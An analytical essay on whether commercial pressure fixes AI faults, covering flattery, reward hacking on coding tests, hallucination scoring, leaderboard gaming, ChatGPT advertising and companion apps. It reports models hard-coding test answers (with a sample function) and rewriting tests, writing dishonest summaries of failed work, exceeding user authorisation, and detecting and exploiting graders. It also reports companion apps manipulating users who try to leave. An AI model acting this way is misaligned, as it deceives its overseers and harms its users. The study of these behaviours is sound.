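OpenAI most clearly rejected immediate approval as a goal in the 29 October 2026 version of its Model Spec. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes passages in which OpenAI warns that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people where they most need its abilities. OpenAI wants the model to consider how users might respond if they had more information or more time to think. For instance, if someone is about to send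 an angry email, the model can mention that they may regret it, but it should not decide for them that they already regret it.

This is close to Kleinberg and colleagues' distinction between the impulsive side and the considered side, and it answers the objection of paternalism by leaving the decision with the user. Mowshowitz, a writer who compared the new text with the old, thought the two were similar overall and complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they teach the model little about difficult cases. Flattery produces many difficult cases. For example, a user may say that they have already quit their job to start a business and want only encouragement. The rules give reasons both to respect that request and to mention that the business plan doesn't identify any customers.

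Personalisation will make such cases more common. It was among the priorities of the code red, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI has added guidance on how the model should use past conversations and memories to understand what people want. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that giving models a profile of the user made them more likely to agree when they should not. The more ChatGPT remembers about its users, the better it can predict both what would help them and what they would like to hear.

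## Which faults do paying customers help to fix?

Coding models offer the best case for the view that commerce helps correction. Customers don't want to pay for programs that don't work, and they can often tell within hours whether the product has failed and move to a rival's model the same day. Flattery is more awkward for a company to fix because many users enjoy it.

### Programs that only pass their tests

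Programmers check their code with tests, which run it on sample inputs and compare the results with the right answers. AI developers also use tests as a reward signal, since a computer can run them millions of times at little cost. Passing the tests is a proxy for being a working program.

Suppose a shop owner asks a coding model for a function that adds 20 per cent tax to a price, and supplies two tests. An item at £10 should come to £12, and one at £50 should come to £60. The model could write this:

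```python
def price_with_tax(price):
    if price == 10:
        return 12
    if price == 50:
        return 60
    return 0
```

Both tests pass, and the first person to buy a £30 item gets it free.

Models have also found less obvious ways to cheat. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists several from software tasks, including changing the expected results and working out how the grader operates. ImpossibleBench detects such behaviour directly, using coding tasks that can only be passed by cheating. Leading models often pass, according to *Truthgate* (2026), which reuses some of the tasks. Some rewrite the tests, and others redefine what "equals" means so that a wrong answer counts as a match.

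On ordinary tasks, researchers can hold some tests back. *EvilGenie* (2025) withholds a random 30 per cent of each problem's tests, up to a maximum of ten, without telling the model. *SpecBench* (2026) turns the same idea into a number:

reward hacking gap = pass rate on visible tests − pass rate on hidden tests

The tax function would score 100 per cent on the visible tests and probably zero on the hidden ones. An honest mistake that the visible tests miss would also produce a gap between the two scores, so the gap is only a rough guide to cheating.

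Programmers have good reason to object when a model fakes success, because this does them more harm than an admitted failure. A programmer who knows that the model couldn't finish can take over at once, but one who thinks it succeeded may build on the broken part for a week before finding out. AI developers also have their own reasons to fix this fault. Their engineers use the same models, and the fault may lead to others. *Truthgate* cites research in which models that learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to misbehave in other ways.

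### How far developers have reduced it

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, sometimes passed tests by returning the expected values or altering the tests. When training Claude 4, the company monitored more closely for cheating, changed the tasks that allowed it, and rewrote instructions to match what the reward signal rewarded. When it released Claude 4 that May, it reported that the models were 65 per cent less likely than Claude 3.7 Sonnet to take shortcuts on tasks prone to them. The improvement took about three months, and no group of loyal users asked for the old behaviour back.

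Anthropic has reported further progress in its system cards, which describe how it tested each model. In one evaluation, a model summarises a coding session in which tests fail and features are missing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2 per cent of the time, compared with 4.6 per cent for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, according to Digital Applied (2026). Honest summaries matter more as programmers hand over longer jobs, because someone who reads only the summary won't see a faked test.

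OpenAI got a similar result from a test it built after an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The test gives a model a hard or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond what the user authorised. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases when run without the product's safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none.

Other results are less favourable. On impossible coding problems, Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released to selected organisations in April 2026, cheated 37.5 per cent of the time. Telling it not to cheat reduced this to 20 per cent. Both rates were lower than those of any earlier Claude model, according to *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of the results. But a customer who explicitly told the model not to cheat would expect it to obey more than 80 per cent of the time.

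The security company Endor Labs tested Fable 5 on 200 security-related coding tasks and confirmed cheating on 38, the most it had recorded since tightening its prompts. In almost every case, the model had reproduced a published fix it remembered from training. This misleads a buyer who uses the score to judge how well the model will handle new code, though it would not bother a programmer who needed that exact fix.

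Customers have even less chance of noticing what happens during training. Digital Applied reports that in coding tasks where cheating the grader was easy, about 24 per cent of Fable 5's training episodes contained hidden signs that the model had detected it was being graded. In 6 per cent, the model was actively exploiting this. A model that behaves well because it detects a test could satisfy customers for a long time. Anthropic looked for this itself, and customer complaints would not have revealed it.

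### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

A confident wrong answer is harder to spot than a broken program. Someone who asks a chatbot for a fact usually doesn't know it, so a false answer looks much like a true one until something goes wrong.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and none got the title or the year right. They argue that a model would make some such mistakes even if its training data contained no errors. Facts such as birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one it has not learned.

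Their second argument is that later training leaves the habit of guessing in place because most tests count only correct answers. "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer, while a guess has some chance of being right, so developers who choose models by these tests will favour models that guess.

Suppose a model knows 50 answers out of 100 and has a 20 per cent chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it guesses them all, it gets 10 more right and 40 wrong. Whether that was wise depends on the scoring:

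| Scoring rule | Model admits ignorance | Model guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Count correct answers | 50 | 60 |
| Subtract 1 point for each wrong answer | 50 | 20 |
| Subtract 9 points for each wrong answer | 50 | −300 |

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it must be before answering, and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. If the required confidence is t, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, so a guess raises the expected score only if its chance of being right is above t. A penalty of 1 corresponds to 50 per cent confidence, and a penalty of 9 to 90 per cent. They want the most widely used tests to adopt these rules, because adding a separate test for guessing won't change much while the main tests still reward it.

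One test that does penalise wrong answers is Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, which asks factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, reports a "hallucination rate" for each one:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

Correct answers do not count in this formula, so a rate of 50 per cent doesn't mean that half of all answers are wrong. It means that when the model failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one half the time. These are the rates for leading models in autumn 2026, from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026):

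| Model | Company | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 59% |

The range is so wide that it probably reflects different choices by the companies as well as differences in skill. An earlier version of the test shows the drawback of each choice. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Argon answered 50 per cent of the questions correctly, with a hallucination rate of 15 per cent, while GPT-6 Astra answered 63 per cent correctly, with a rate of 51 per cent. Out of 100 questions, Argon gave about 8 wrong answers and Astra about 19. Subtracting wrong answers from right ones leaves the two models within about two points of each other.

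On these figures, Argon is the better choice for a customer once a wrong answer does slightly more harm than a right answer does good. A lawyer checking citations would probably want Argon, and a novelist looking for ideas might prefer Astra. The market can serve both if they know how the models differ.

Some companies have cut their models' hallucination rates sharply. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's rate fell from 92 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent with GPT-6 Astra. Google's rate was 88 per cent with Gemini 3 Pro and fell by 38 percentage points with the next version, according to *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* in The Decoder. The press now treats a low rate as a selling point. A headline in Martindale's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) called Carbon the least likely to hallucinate, although Artificial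 Analysis ranked it second to Argon.

OpenAI's rate then rose from 50 per cent with GPT-6 Astra to 59 per cent with GPT-6.2 Astra. Part of this apparent setback may come from the formula. Suppose a model answers 60 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines 20, for a rate of 50 per cent. If it then learns the correct answers to 6 of the questions it declined, its rate rises to 59 per cent even though it gives no more wrong answers, so a buyer who compared only the rates would reject the better model.

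### Buyers rely on proxies too

Few customers can test every model on their own work, so many consult public rankings. One of the most popular has been Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by its users' votes. It hides the models' names from voters so they can't favour a brand, but they can still prefer an answer for its style. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) also warns that developers can fit their models to the formats and subjects that score well there.

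Meta showed how this can mislead buyers in April 2025, when it announced its Llama 4 models. A version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had tuned for conversation ranked second on Chatbot Arena, but the version it released to the public later ranked about 32nd. The Arena's operators said that Meta should have made the difference clearer. They tightened their rules and published more than 2,000 of the votes, in which many of the winning answers were long, cheerful and full of emojis.

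Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticised the ranking itself. The paper found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions before the Llama 4 release, and that large companies could publish their best result and withhold the rest. Picking the best of many results favours luck. If 27 equally good versions each had a score with a typical error of 10 points, the luckiest would look about 20 points better than it was. New votes after release would gradually correct that error, but not an advantage in style, because new voters may like the same things as the old ones.

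The operators replied that the paper contained factual errors and that any developer could test versions privately, so a company that tested more often was not being favoured unfairly. This reply addresses the charge of favouritism better than it addresses the statistical problem. The paper acknowledged that some of the faults may have built up gradually as the operators made concessions to large providers. The operators have since switched their default ranking to one that adjusts for length and formatting. This also corrects a proxy, but it can't remove people's preference for being told they are right.

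Artificial Analysis has also changed its tests to make gaming harder. In the October 2026 version of its overall index, 60 per cent of the score came from tests with private questions or answers (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Artificial Analysis also dropped 600 published questions from AA-Omniscience. It added a coding test that gives a model zero for looking up the solution and measures whether a software project's maintainers would accept the model's change, which is closer to what a customer wants than a count of passed tests.

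Artificial Analysis's methodology gives accuracy twice the weight of avoiding wrong guesses, at 10 and 5 per cent of the index's total. Even so, in the example with 100 questions, the model that admits ignorance outscores the one that always guesses. It earns 10 points, 5 for accuracy and 5 for avoiding wrong guesses, while the model that always guesses earns only 6, all for accuracy. A ranking can therefore show buyers a hidden fault and give developers a commercial reason to fix it, as long as someone chooses to measure that fault and gets the formula right.

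### Where the pressure stops

Customers press hardest for the repair of faults that they notice, dislike and suffer from themselves. Search spam is similar, because both the searcher and the search company want it gone. The pressure weakens when any of these is missing:

| Fault | Do customers notice? | Do they dislike it? | Who is harmed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program that only passes its tests | Usually, when it breaks | Yes | The customer |
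| A confident wrong answer | Sometimes, later | Yes | The customer, and anyone who relies on the answer |
| Good behaviour only when a grader is watching | Rarely | They would if they knew | Anyone affected by the model's work |
| Flattery | Often not | Many like it | The user, and people close to them |
| Convincing fake reviews, written to order | Yes | No, they asked for them | Shoppers |

Customers can also stop noticing a fault they used to catch. Programmers who once read every line of a model's code may come to trust its summaries, which makes test-gaming harder for them to see. Test-gaming could then return even if developers fix every fault that customers report.

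Better measurement helps with hidden faults, but not with faults that customers welcome or that harm other people. A seller who orders 500 fake reviews wants them to be convincing, and a better model will write more convincing ones. The shoppers who believe the reviews are not the AI company's customers and may never learn which model wrote them.

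## Does it matter whether advertisers, subscribers or businesses pay?

Most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing for it, so they can't push OpenAI to fix its faults by cancelling a subscription. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* cites a reported 35 million subscribers to the main paid plans, Plus and Pro, among 800 million weekly users in October 2025, or about 4 per cent. In 2026, OpenAI began earning money from many of the others by showing them advertisements. Advertisers, subscribers and businesses reward a company for different things, so who pays may affect which faults it wants to fix.

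### What each source of income rewards

| Who pays | What raises the company's income | Where this fails users |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisers | More use, especially by people who are about to buy something | The best answer may leave nothing to sell |
| Subscribers on a flat fee | Renewals, while heavy use adds cost | People may renew because they depend on the product |
| Businesses | Finished work that is worth more than it costs | The harm may fall on someone other than the client |

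Advertising gives a company a reason to keep its free users, which benefits them to some extent. But users are worth much more to the company at some moments than at others. An OpenAI executive said that 20 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users show "commercial intent", according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI says ChatGPT ad revenues have grown 25% in weeks*. Someone who asks how to mend a kettle is worth more to an advertiser if the answer fails and they start looking for a new one than if it works. Brin and Page made the same point about search engines in 1998.

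With a flat subscription, a long conversation costs the company money. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and each message costs 1 cent to answer. The company keeps $17 if the subscriber sends 300 messages and loses $10 if they send 3,000. It would prefer to settle a question in one message instead of ten, and so would most users. It would also like to use a cheaper, weaker model, as long as subscribers don't cancel.

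A company can reward flattery without selling any advertising. A subscriber who depends on a chatbot is unlikely to cancel, even if it does them little good. After OpenAI removed GPT-4o, a flattering model, in August 2025, it restored the model for paying users. OpenAI had also released and withdrawn a flattering update that April, more than nine months before ChatGPT carried its first ad.

A business that buys finished work has good reason to check it, which is why coding models have improved in the ways their customers can see. But a business and the people who use its chatbot may want different things. An airline might be happy with a complaints chatbot that talks passengers out of refunds they are owed. Many business customers also pay by usage, so a model that needs three attempts at a task may earn its developer more than one that succeeds on the first, at least until the customer compares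 suppliers.

### From a test to a billion dollars

OpenAI announced its advertising plans on 16 January 2026, about six weeks after the code red delayed them. The test began on 9 February with adults in the US on the free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company matches ads to the current conversation, past chats and the user's earlier responses to ads, so someone looking for recipes might see an ad for meal kits. Free users can opt out of ads if they accept fewer messages a day.

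ChatGPT's first advertisers paid $60 for every thousand views and had to commit at least $200,000, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT ads finally leave the US*. Within six weeks, ad revenue had reached an annual rate of $100 million. In May, OpenAI added a self-service tool and let advertisers pay by the click (*New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*, OpenAI).

On 31 August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put ChatGPT's annualised ad revenue at $1 billion. That is about $83 million a month, according to a calculation reported by Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI's David Dugan says ChatGPT ads passed a $1bn run rate*. ChatGPT carried ads in more than 40 countries at that point and in 63 by late September. By 21 October, it carried them in 89, and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

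Advertising was still a small part of OpenAI's business. The company's total revenue was already running at about $20 billion a year by the end of 2025. Advertising revenue of $1 billion a year comes to less than a dollar for each of its more than one billion weekly users. A Plus subscriber pays $240 a year, so on these figures OpenAI would lose more by annoying one subscriber into cancelling than by losing the advertising income from 200 typical users. Google, by contrast, gets most of its revenue from advertising.

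The way advertisers pay has also changed. At launch they paid for views, so income depended on how many ads people saw. By August, in most campaigns, they paid by the click or aimed at an outcome, such as a purchase. This gives OpenAI less reason to prolong idle chat, since a bored user who buys nothing earns it little, but more reason to lead people to buy.

OpenAI also had more ad space than it could sell. The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reported that the company has signed deals with two advertising technology companies to fill the unused space. While space goes unsold, extra conversations add cost and little income. Each additional conversation becomes worth more as OpenAI fills that space.

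### How OpenAI keeps ads apart from answers

OpenAI published five principles before it showed any ads, in OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026):

- Mission alignment: advertising supports OpenAI's mission and makes AI more accessible.
- Answer independence: ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and they are always separate and clearly labelled.
- Conversation privacy: advertisers do not see conversations, and OpenAI never sells them users' data.
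- Choice and control: users can turn off personalisation and clear the data used for ads, and there will always be a way to avoid ads, including a paid plan.
- Long-term value: OpenAI does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, and puts users' trust and experience ahead of revenue.

It also said that during the test it would not show ads to users it believed were under 18, or near sensitive subjects such as health and politics.

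In October, OpenAI explained how it carries out the second principle. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes the steps:

1. The ad system turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and uses them to look up ads that might match.
2. A language model trained for this job interprets the conversation and nominates candidates.
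3. Further checks cover each ad's relevance, the engagement it is likely to get, the advertiser's budget and OpenAI's policies.
4. An auction decides which ad appears and what the advertiser pays.
5. A final check drops ads that are inappropriate or arrive too late.

ChatGPT places the ad below its reply, with a neutral introduction written by another model. The ad system runs on its own models and code, so the reply appears even if the ad system fails. The ad system needs access to the conversation, but OpenAI says nothing it produces affects the reply.

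OpenAI's help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, describes its ad auction as "relevance-weighted" and "second-price". In a typical auction of this kind, the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the winner pays just enough to keep first place. Suppose one advertiser bids $5 a click with a relevance of 0.4, and another bids $3 with a relevance of 0.8. Their scores are 2.0 and 2.4, so the lower bidder wins and pays $2.50, because 2.50 × 0.8 equals the rival's 2.0. The weighting protects users from rich advertisers with irrelevant products, but it doesn't help users who would have been better off not buying anything.

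### What separate systems leave open

Google's firewall between ads and search did not keep revenue targets out of the search team's planning. Similarly, OpenAI's separation of ads from answers can stop an advertiser from changing an answer, but it doesn't determine how OpenAI chooses the model that writes the answers.

Suppose OpenAI compares two versions of ChatGPT in an A/B test. When a user asks about a jammed printer, version A explains how to clean the rollers. Version B gives a shorter explanation and then compares some new printers. Neither version interacts with the ad system, but version B's conversations give that system more to match ads to, so they earn more ad revenue. If managers count ad revenue among the results, they will tend to choose version B, even though its answers are still independent of the ads.

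OpenAI's principles would forbid this choice if managers apply them when selecting models, since answers are supposed to be "optimized based on what's most helpful to you". In March the company also said it would not optimise responses for revenue. The principles rule out optimising for time spent, but they are less clear about return visits, which OpenAI also tracks. Before February, a free user's return visit mainly cost OpenAI money in the short run. Now it may also bring in money, which gives the company another reason to favour a model that people return to.

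OpenAI checks how users react to ads. In March it reported that ads had no effect on its measures of consumer trust and that users rarely dismissed them. In August it said that its measures of trust, relevance and experience remained strong. These measures would probably reveal ads that people find irritating or creepy. They are less suited to detecting version B, because someone who has bought a printer they didn't need may be happy with it.

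OpenAI is also changing its ad formats. In October, it introduced visual ads that appear while ChatGPT is working, for example when it is generating an image (OpenAI, *Building advertising for the way people use AI*, 2026). Schoon (2026), in *ChatGPT is adding new ads*, describes this as bringing advertising to the processing time between prompts. The ads remain outside the answer, but OpenAI now earns money while users wait, so it has slightly less incentive to make ChatGPT faster. OpenAI also plans to explore "more native ways" for businesses to reach users. In advertising, "native" usually means that an ad resembles the material around it, so OpenAI will find it harder to keep such ads visibly separate.

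### Is free access worth the risk?

OpenAI defends advertising by saying that ads help pay for the computers behind its free and cheap plans, so people who can't afford a larger subscription get better models and fewer limits. This is a serious argument, because a student who can't spare $20 a month is probably better off with a good chatbot that shows ads than with a poor chatbot or none.

The same people are also harmed if advertising makes the product worse. Researchers who created 91 simulated ChatGPT accounts found that those representing lower-income users were more likely to see ads, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. OpenAI could reply that these users' access most needs funding.

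Anthropic took the opposite position on 4 February, days before the test began, when it said Claude would remain free of ads. It ruled out both sponsored links beside conversations and advertisers' influence on answers. It argued that even a clearly separate ad gives a company a motive to increase how long people spend with a chatbot and how often they return, although the most useful conversation may be a short one. Anthropic's policy addresses this motive, which OpenAI's separation of ads from answers leaves in place.

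The pledge to stay ad-free cost Anthropic less than it would have cost OpenAI, because Anthropic earns its money from businesses and subscribers. It was also good marketing, and Anthropic built its first Super Bowl campaign around it. The pledge is therefore only weak evidence that a company will give up growth for its users' sake. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* predicts that Anthropic's ad-free status is probably temporary, since companies often grow without ads and add them later. Altman called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" in 2024, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* (2026), and OpenAI adopted it less than two years later.

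Zoë Hitzig, an economist who worked as a researcher at OpenAI, resigned as the test began and explained why in a guest essay for The New York Times. She accepted that AI is expensive to run and did not think advertising was wrong in itself. She expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles but feared that later ones would not, because the company was building a business with strong incentives to override its own rules. She argued that users had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious doubts partly because they believed it had no ulterior motive. The alternatives she proposed included independent oversight with binding powers and a surcharge on businesses to subsidise free access.

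John Battelle, who has written a history of search, reacted similarly in *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (2026). He found the ads harmless enough but recognised Google's approach of 25 years earlier, and he noticed that OpenAI had reserved the right to add new formats and objectives, a right it has since used. By October, however, OpenAI was still labelling ads and keeping them out of its answers, so the part of Hitzig's prediction about broken rules had not come true. Eight months is a short test, especially while ads bring in a small share of revenue.

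### When do profit and welfare agree?

A company that thinks far enough ahead may show fewer ads without anyone forcing it to. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*, model a company that decides, each time a non-subscriber asks a question, whether to include an ad with the answer. An ad earns money if the user engages with the answer. Ad-free answers make users more likely to stay and eventually subscribe, while repeated ads make them more likely to leave. In the basic model, people who leave never return and subscribers never cancel. The company should show an ad when:

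expected ad revenue now ≥ β × future value lost by showing the ad

β is a number between 0 and 1 that represents how much the company cares about the next period. Suppose an ad would bring in 6 cents, the user has a 90 per cent chance of engaging, and β is 0.95. Expected revenue is 5.4 cents. If the ad reduces the user's future value to the company by 8 cents, the weighted loss is 7.6 cents and the company should leave it out. If the reduction is only 4 cents, the weighted loss is 3.8 cents and it should show the ad.

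In simulations by Zhang and colleagues with 500 users over 20 periods, a company that always showed ads earned more at first but lost users and gained fewer subscribers. Switching to ad-free answers later did not make up for the loss. This is consistent with Google's finding that showing fewer ads could be more profitable in the long run. Zhang and colleagues also find that stronger competition favours ad-free answers, though partly because they assume that competition makes such answers more valuable to the company's future.

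Real subscribers are less loyal than those in the model. Zhang and colleagues show that their approach still works if some cancel, but ads can also lead subscribers to switch to a cheaper plan. *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (Rosendo-Rios and Shukla, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,063 participants, in which a single ad-supported option attracted paying subscribers to downgrade as well as free users to upgrade. Offering two such options reduced the downgrading. OpenAI has something like the second arrangement, with ads on both its free plan and Go.

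To find out when profitable choices are also good for society, Zhang and colleagues define welfare as the company's earnings plus the users' benefit. They prove that the most profitable choice and the best one for welfare are the same whenever the company's long-run gain from its preferred choice is greater than:

2U + [2β/(1 − β)] × (the larger of U and D)

U is the most a user can benefit from one question, and D is the most a subscriber can benefit from one period. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the two choices can differ only when the company is nearly indifferent.

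But "close" covers a wide range. With β at 0.95, as in the paper's simulations, 2β/(1 − β) is 38, so the company's gain must be more than 40 times U. At the launch price of $60 per thousand views, an ad brings in 6 cents. If ads don't improve the company's future prospects, that is the most it can gain by showing one, so the guarantee would apply only if no answer were ever worth more than 0.15 cents to a user. Even a decent recipe is worth more than that. Profit and welfare may still agree in many cases outside the guarantee, but the theorem gives little assurance about the ads a company wants to show.

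The model also treats the quality of the answers as fixed. It can help a company decide whether to put an ad under its advice about a printer, but it can't show whether advertising income would gradually change the advice.

### Do ad-funded assistants answer differently?

No published study seems to compare how ad-funded and ad-free assistants answer the same questions in ordinary use. The nearest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers instruct a model to favour a sponsor. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes one by Wu and colleagues, who tested 23 leading models and found that most would recommend a sponsored flight costing about twice as much when gently nudged. A short request from the user for a table was enough to defeat sponsored recommendations in twelve models. These experiments show that a company could easily make its assistant favour sponsors, though they don't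 show that any company has done so. They also show that users have some defence if they think to use it.

Researchers could test OpenAI's claim that its answers are independent of ads by sending the same questions from free accounts with ads and free accounts that have opted out of them. If the answers differed systematically, the ad system would be affecting them. But if both accounts use the same model, this test could not detect whether advertising affects how OpenAI trains or chooses that model. To detect that, researchers would need to compare successive versions over several years, recording, for example, how often each one recommends repairing something and how often it recommends buying a replacement. They would also need to track assistants without ads over the same period, because models may come to recommend purchases more often for other reasons.

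## What happens when retention is the product, as in companion apps?

A companion app offers conversation with an AI character that acts as a friend, mentor or romantic partner. People use it for the conversation itself rather than to finish a task, such as fixing a spreadsheet, so the length of a chat is a reasonable first estimate of how much they enjoyed it. Chat length is also close to what the company sells, because revenue from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising tends to grow when people stay longer and keep coming back. Since reward, usage and revenue all rise together, a developer may not be able to tell from usage figures or accounts that the reward signal is hurting users.

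### How Chai trained for longer conversations

The companion app Chai published an unusually clear account of its early method. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, set out to make chatbots that people would keep talking to:

1. They took GPT-J, a small language model, and fine-tuned it on novels and other literature. Ordinary conversation data had made its replies bland.
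2. They labelled millions of replies from real chats. A reply counted as engaging if the user then sent at least one more message (in later versions, two), and as unengaging if the user stopped.
3. They trained a second, smaller model to predict that label from the recent conversation and the reply.
4. In the live app, the chatbot drafted four replies to each message, and the user saw only the one with the highest score.

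In symbols, the app showed the draft r with the highest value of:

P(user continues | conversation so far, r)

Suppose a user tells a companion app that it is late. One draft reply wishes them good night and has a 15 per cent chance of getting an answer, while another mentions a secret and has a 70 per cent chance. The app shows the second because it is more likely to get an answer, although nobody at the company has told it to keep people up.

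The labels make this worse because they mark the last reply in every conversation as a failure, even when that reply is a friendly goodbye to someone who has to get up early.

In short A/B tests, the method lengthened conversations by about 50 per cent with the larger training sets, and by up to 70 per cent at best. Irvine and colleagues also ran a 30-day test with separate groups of new users. Here they compared three things the scoring model could predict, including whether the user would press the button that asks for a different reply:

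| What the scoring model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These gains are relative to the same chatbot without a scoring model. If 10 in every 100 new users would have been active on day 30 without one, about 13 would have been active with the best version.

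Surprisingly, avoiding replies that people rejected (second row) hardly lengthened conversations but improved retention twice as much as predicting whether people would continue. Conversation length was therefore a poor proxy even for Chai's commercial goal, much as immediate clicks were for Google's advertising staff. Irvine and colleagues corrected the reward by combining the two signals. This brought it closer to retention but did not show whether the people who stayed were better off.

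### What companies do now

GPT-J is tiny by today's standards, and newer systems train the chatbot itself as well as choosing among its drafts. Meta's AI characters are the best-documented recent case. Nie and colleagues found that predictions of users' behaviour were too easy to exploit as a direct reward. But to help pick training examples, they still use a prediction much like Chai's of whether the user will reply within ten minutes.

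Meta's researchers are open about pursuing engagement, and quote the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever: "Mountain identified. Time to climb." Of the eight models that Meta released between August 2024 and April 2025, seven led people to use its characters more regularly and more heavily. Some of the growth came from new features, such as letting characters send unrequested pictures, which helped one version raise regular use by a further 2.1 per cent.

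The team screens for unsafe content and tracks about a dozen qualities of the replies, such as emoji use, preachiness and needless refusals. It fixed an excess of emoji within a few versions, partly because engagement had fallen at the same time. None of the main measures it lists covers whether users become lonelier or more dependent.

Another Meta experiment shows how much a chatbot's behavior depends on the reward signal. When Han and colleagues rewarded a chatbot for earning hearts, it said goodbye too readily and asked about half as many follow-up questions. A model rewarded for continued conversation has the opposite incentive, and neither signal measures whether the person wanted to leave.

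xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made the metric part of the entertainment. It added animated companions to its Grok app in July 2025. One of them, Ani, launched with an affection score that rose as users talked to it and unlocked more sexual behaviour. Another app, Nika AI, has companions write a diary entry about the user once a conversation passes fifty exchanges, according to Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*.

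Most companion app companies publish little about their training, so outsiders have to study the finished products. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) evaluates companion apps for dark patterns, designs that steer people against their own interests. Earlier researchers had looked for these patterns in social media and mobile games.

### What happens when the user says goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot, as they would to a person, which gives the app a chance to persuade them to stay. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six popular apps respond to these goodbyes. In 200 conversations per app, they had GPT-4o play the user for four exchanges, sent a line such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the reply.

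In the five apps other than the wellness app Flourish, 37.4 per cent of the replies were emotionally manipulative. The rates were 59 per cent for PolyBuzz, 57 for Talkie, 31 for Replika, 26.5 for Character.AI and 13.5 for Chai. The most common tactic was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies claimed that the companion would suffer, demanded an answer, hinted at something the user would miss by leaving, or described physically holding the user back.

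Flourish produced no manipulative replies. It belongs to a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and did not sell premium extras at the time. One app isn't enough to prove that ownership or income was the reason, but it shows that a companion app can let people leave without manipulating them.

Chai's low rate is harder to explain, given that its researchers had published a method for prolonging conversations. Chai may have changed its training since 2023, or the method may lengthen chats mainly by making them more entertaining. In either case, researchers can't infer a company's reward signal from its chatbot's behavior. The audit also doesn't show that anyone designed the tactics. It used randomly chosen popular characters on three of the apps, and some users may enjoy possessive characters. But a well-designed app could recognize that a user who says "I think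 I'll log off now" is speaking outside the story.

The researchers then tested whether the tactics work. In one experiment, 1,161 people chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and sent a farewell. They received one of six replies, after which they could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another, 1,137 people read a short exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app:

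| Reply to the farewell | Time spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
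| Claims to need the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people longer, though even the most effective held them for less than two minutes on average. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint, while the pushier replies provoked anger, and people wrote back to object. Many stayed out of politeness. One participant whose companion had grabbed them by the arm offered to come back "after 8:00 pm EST". People did not stay because they were enjoying themselves. Among a sample of those who kept writing, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

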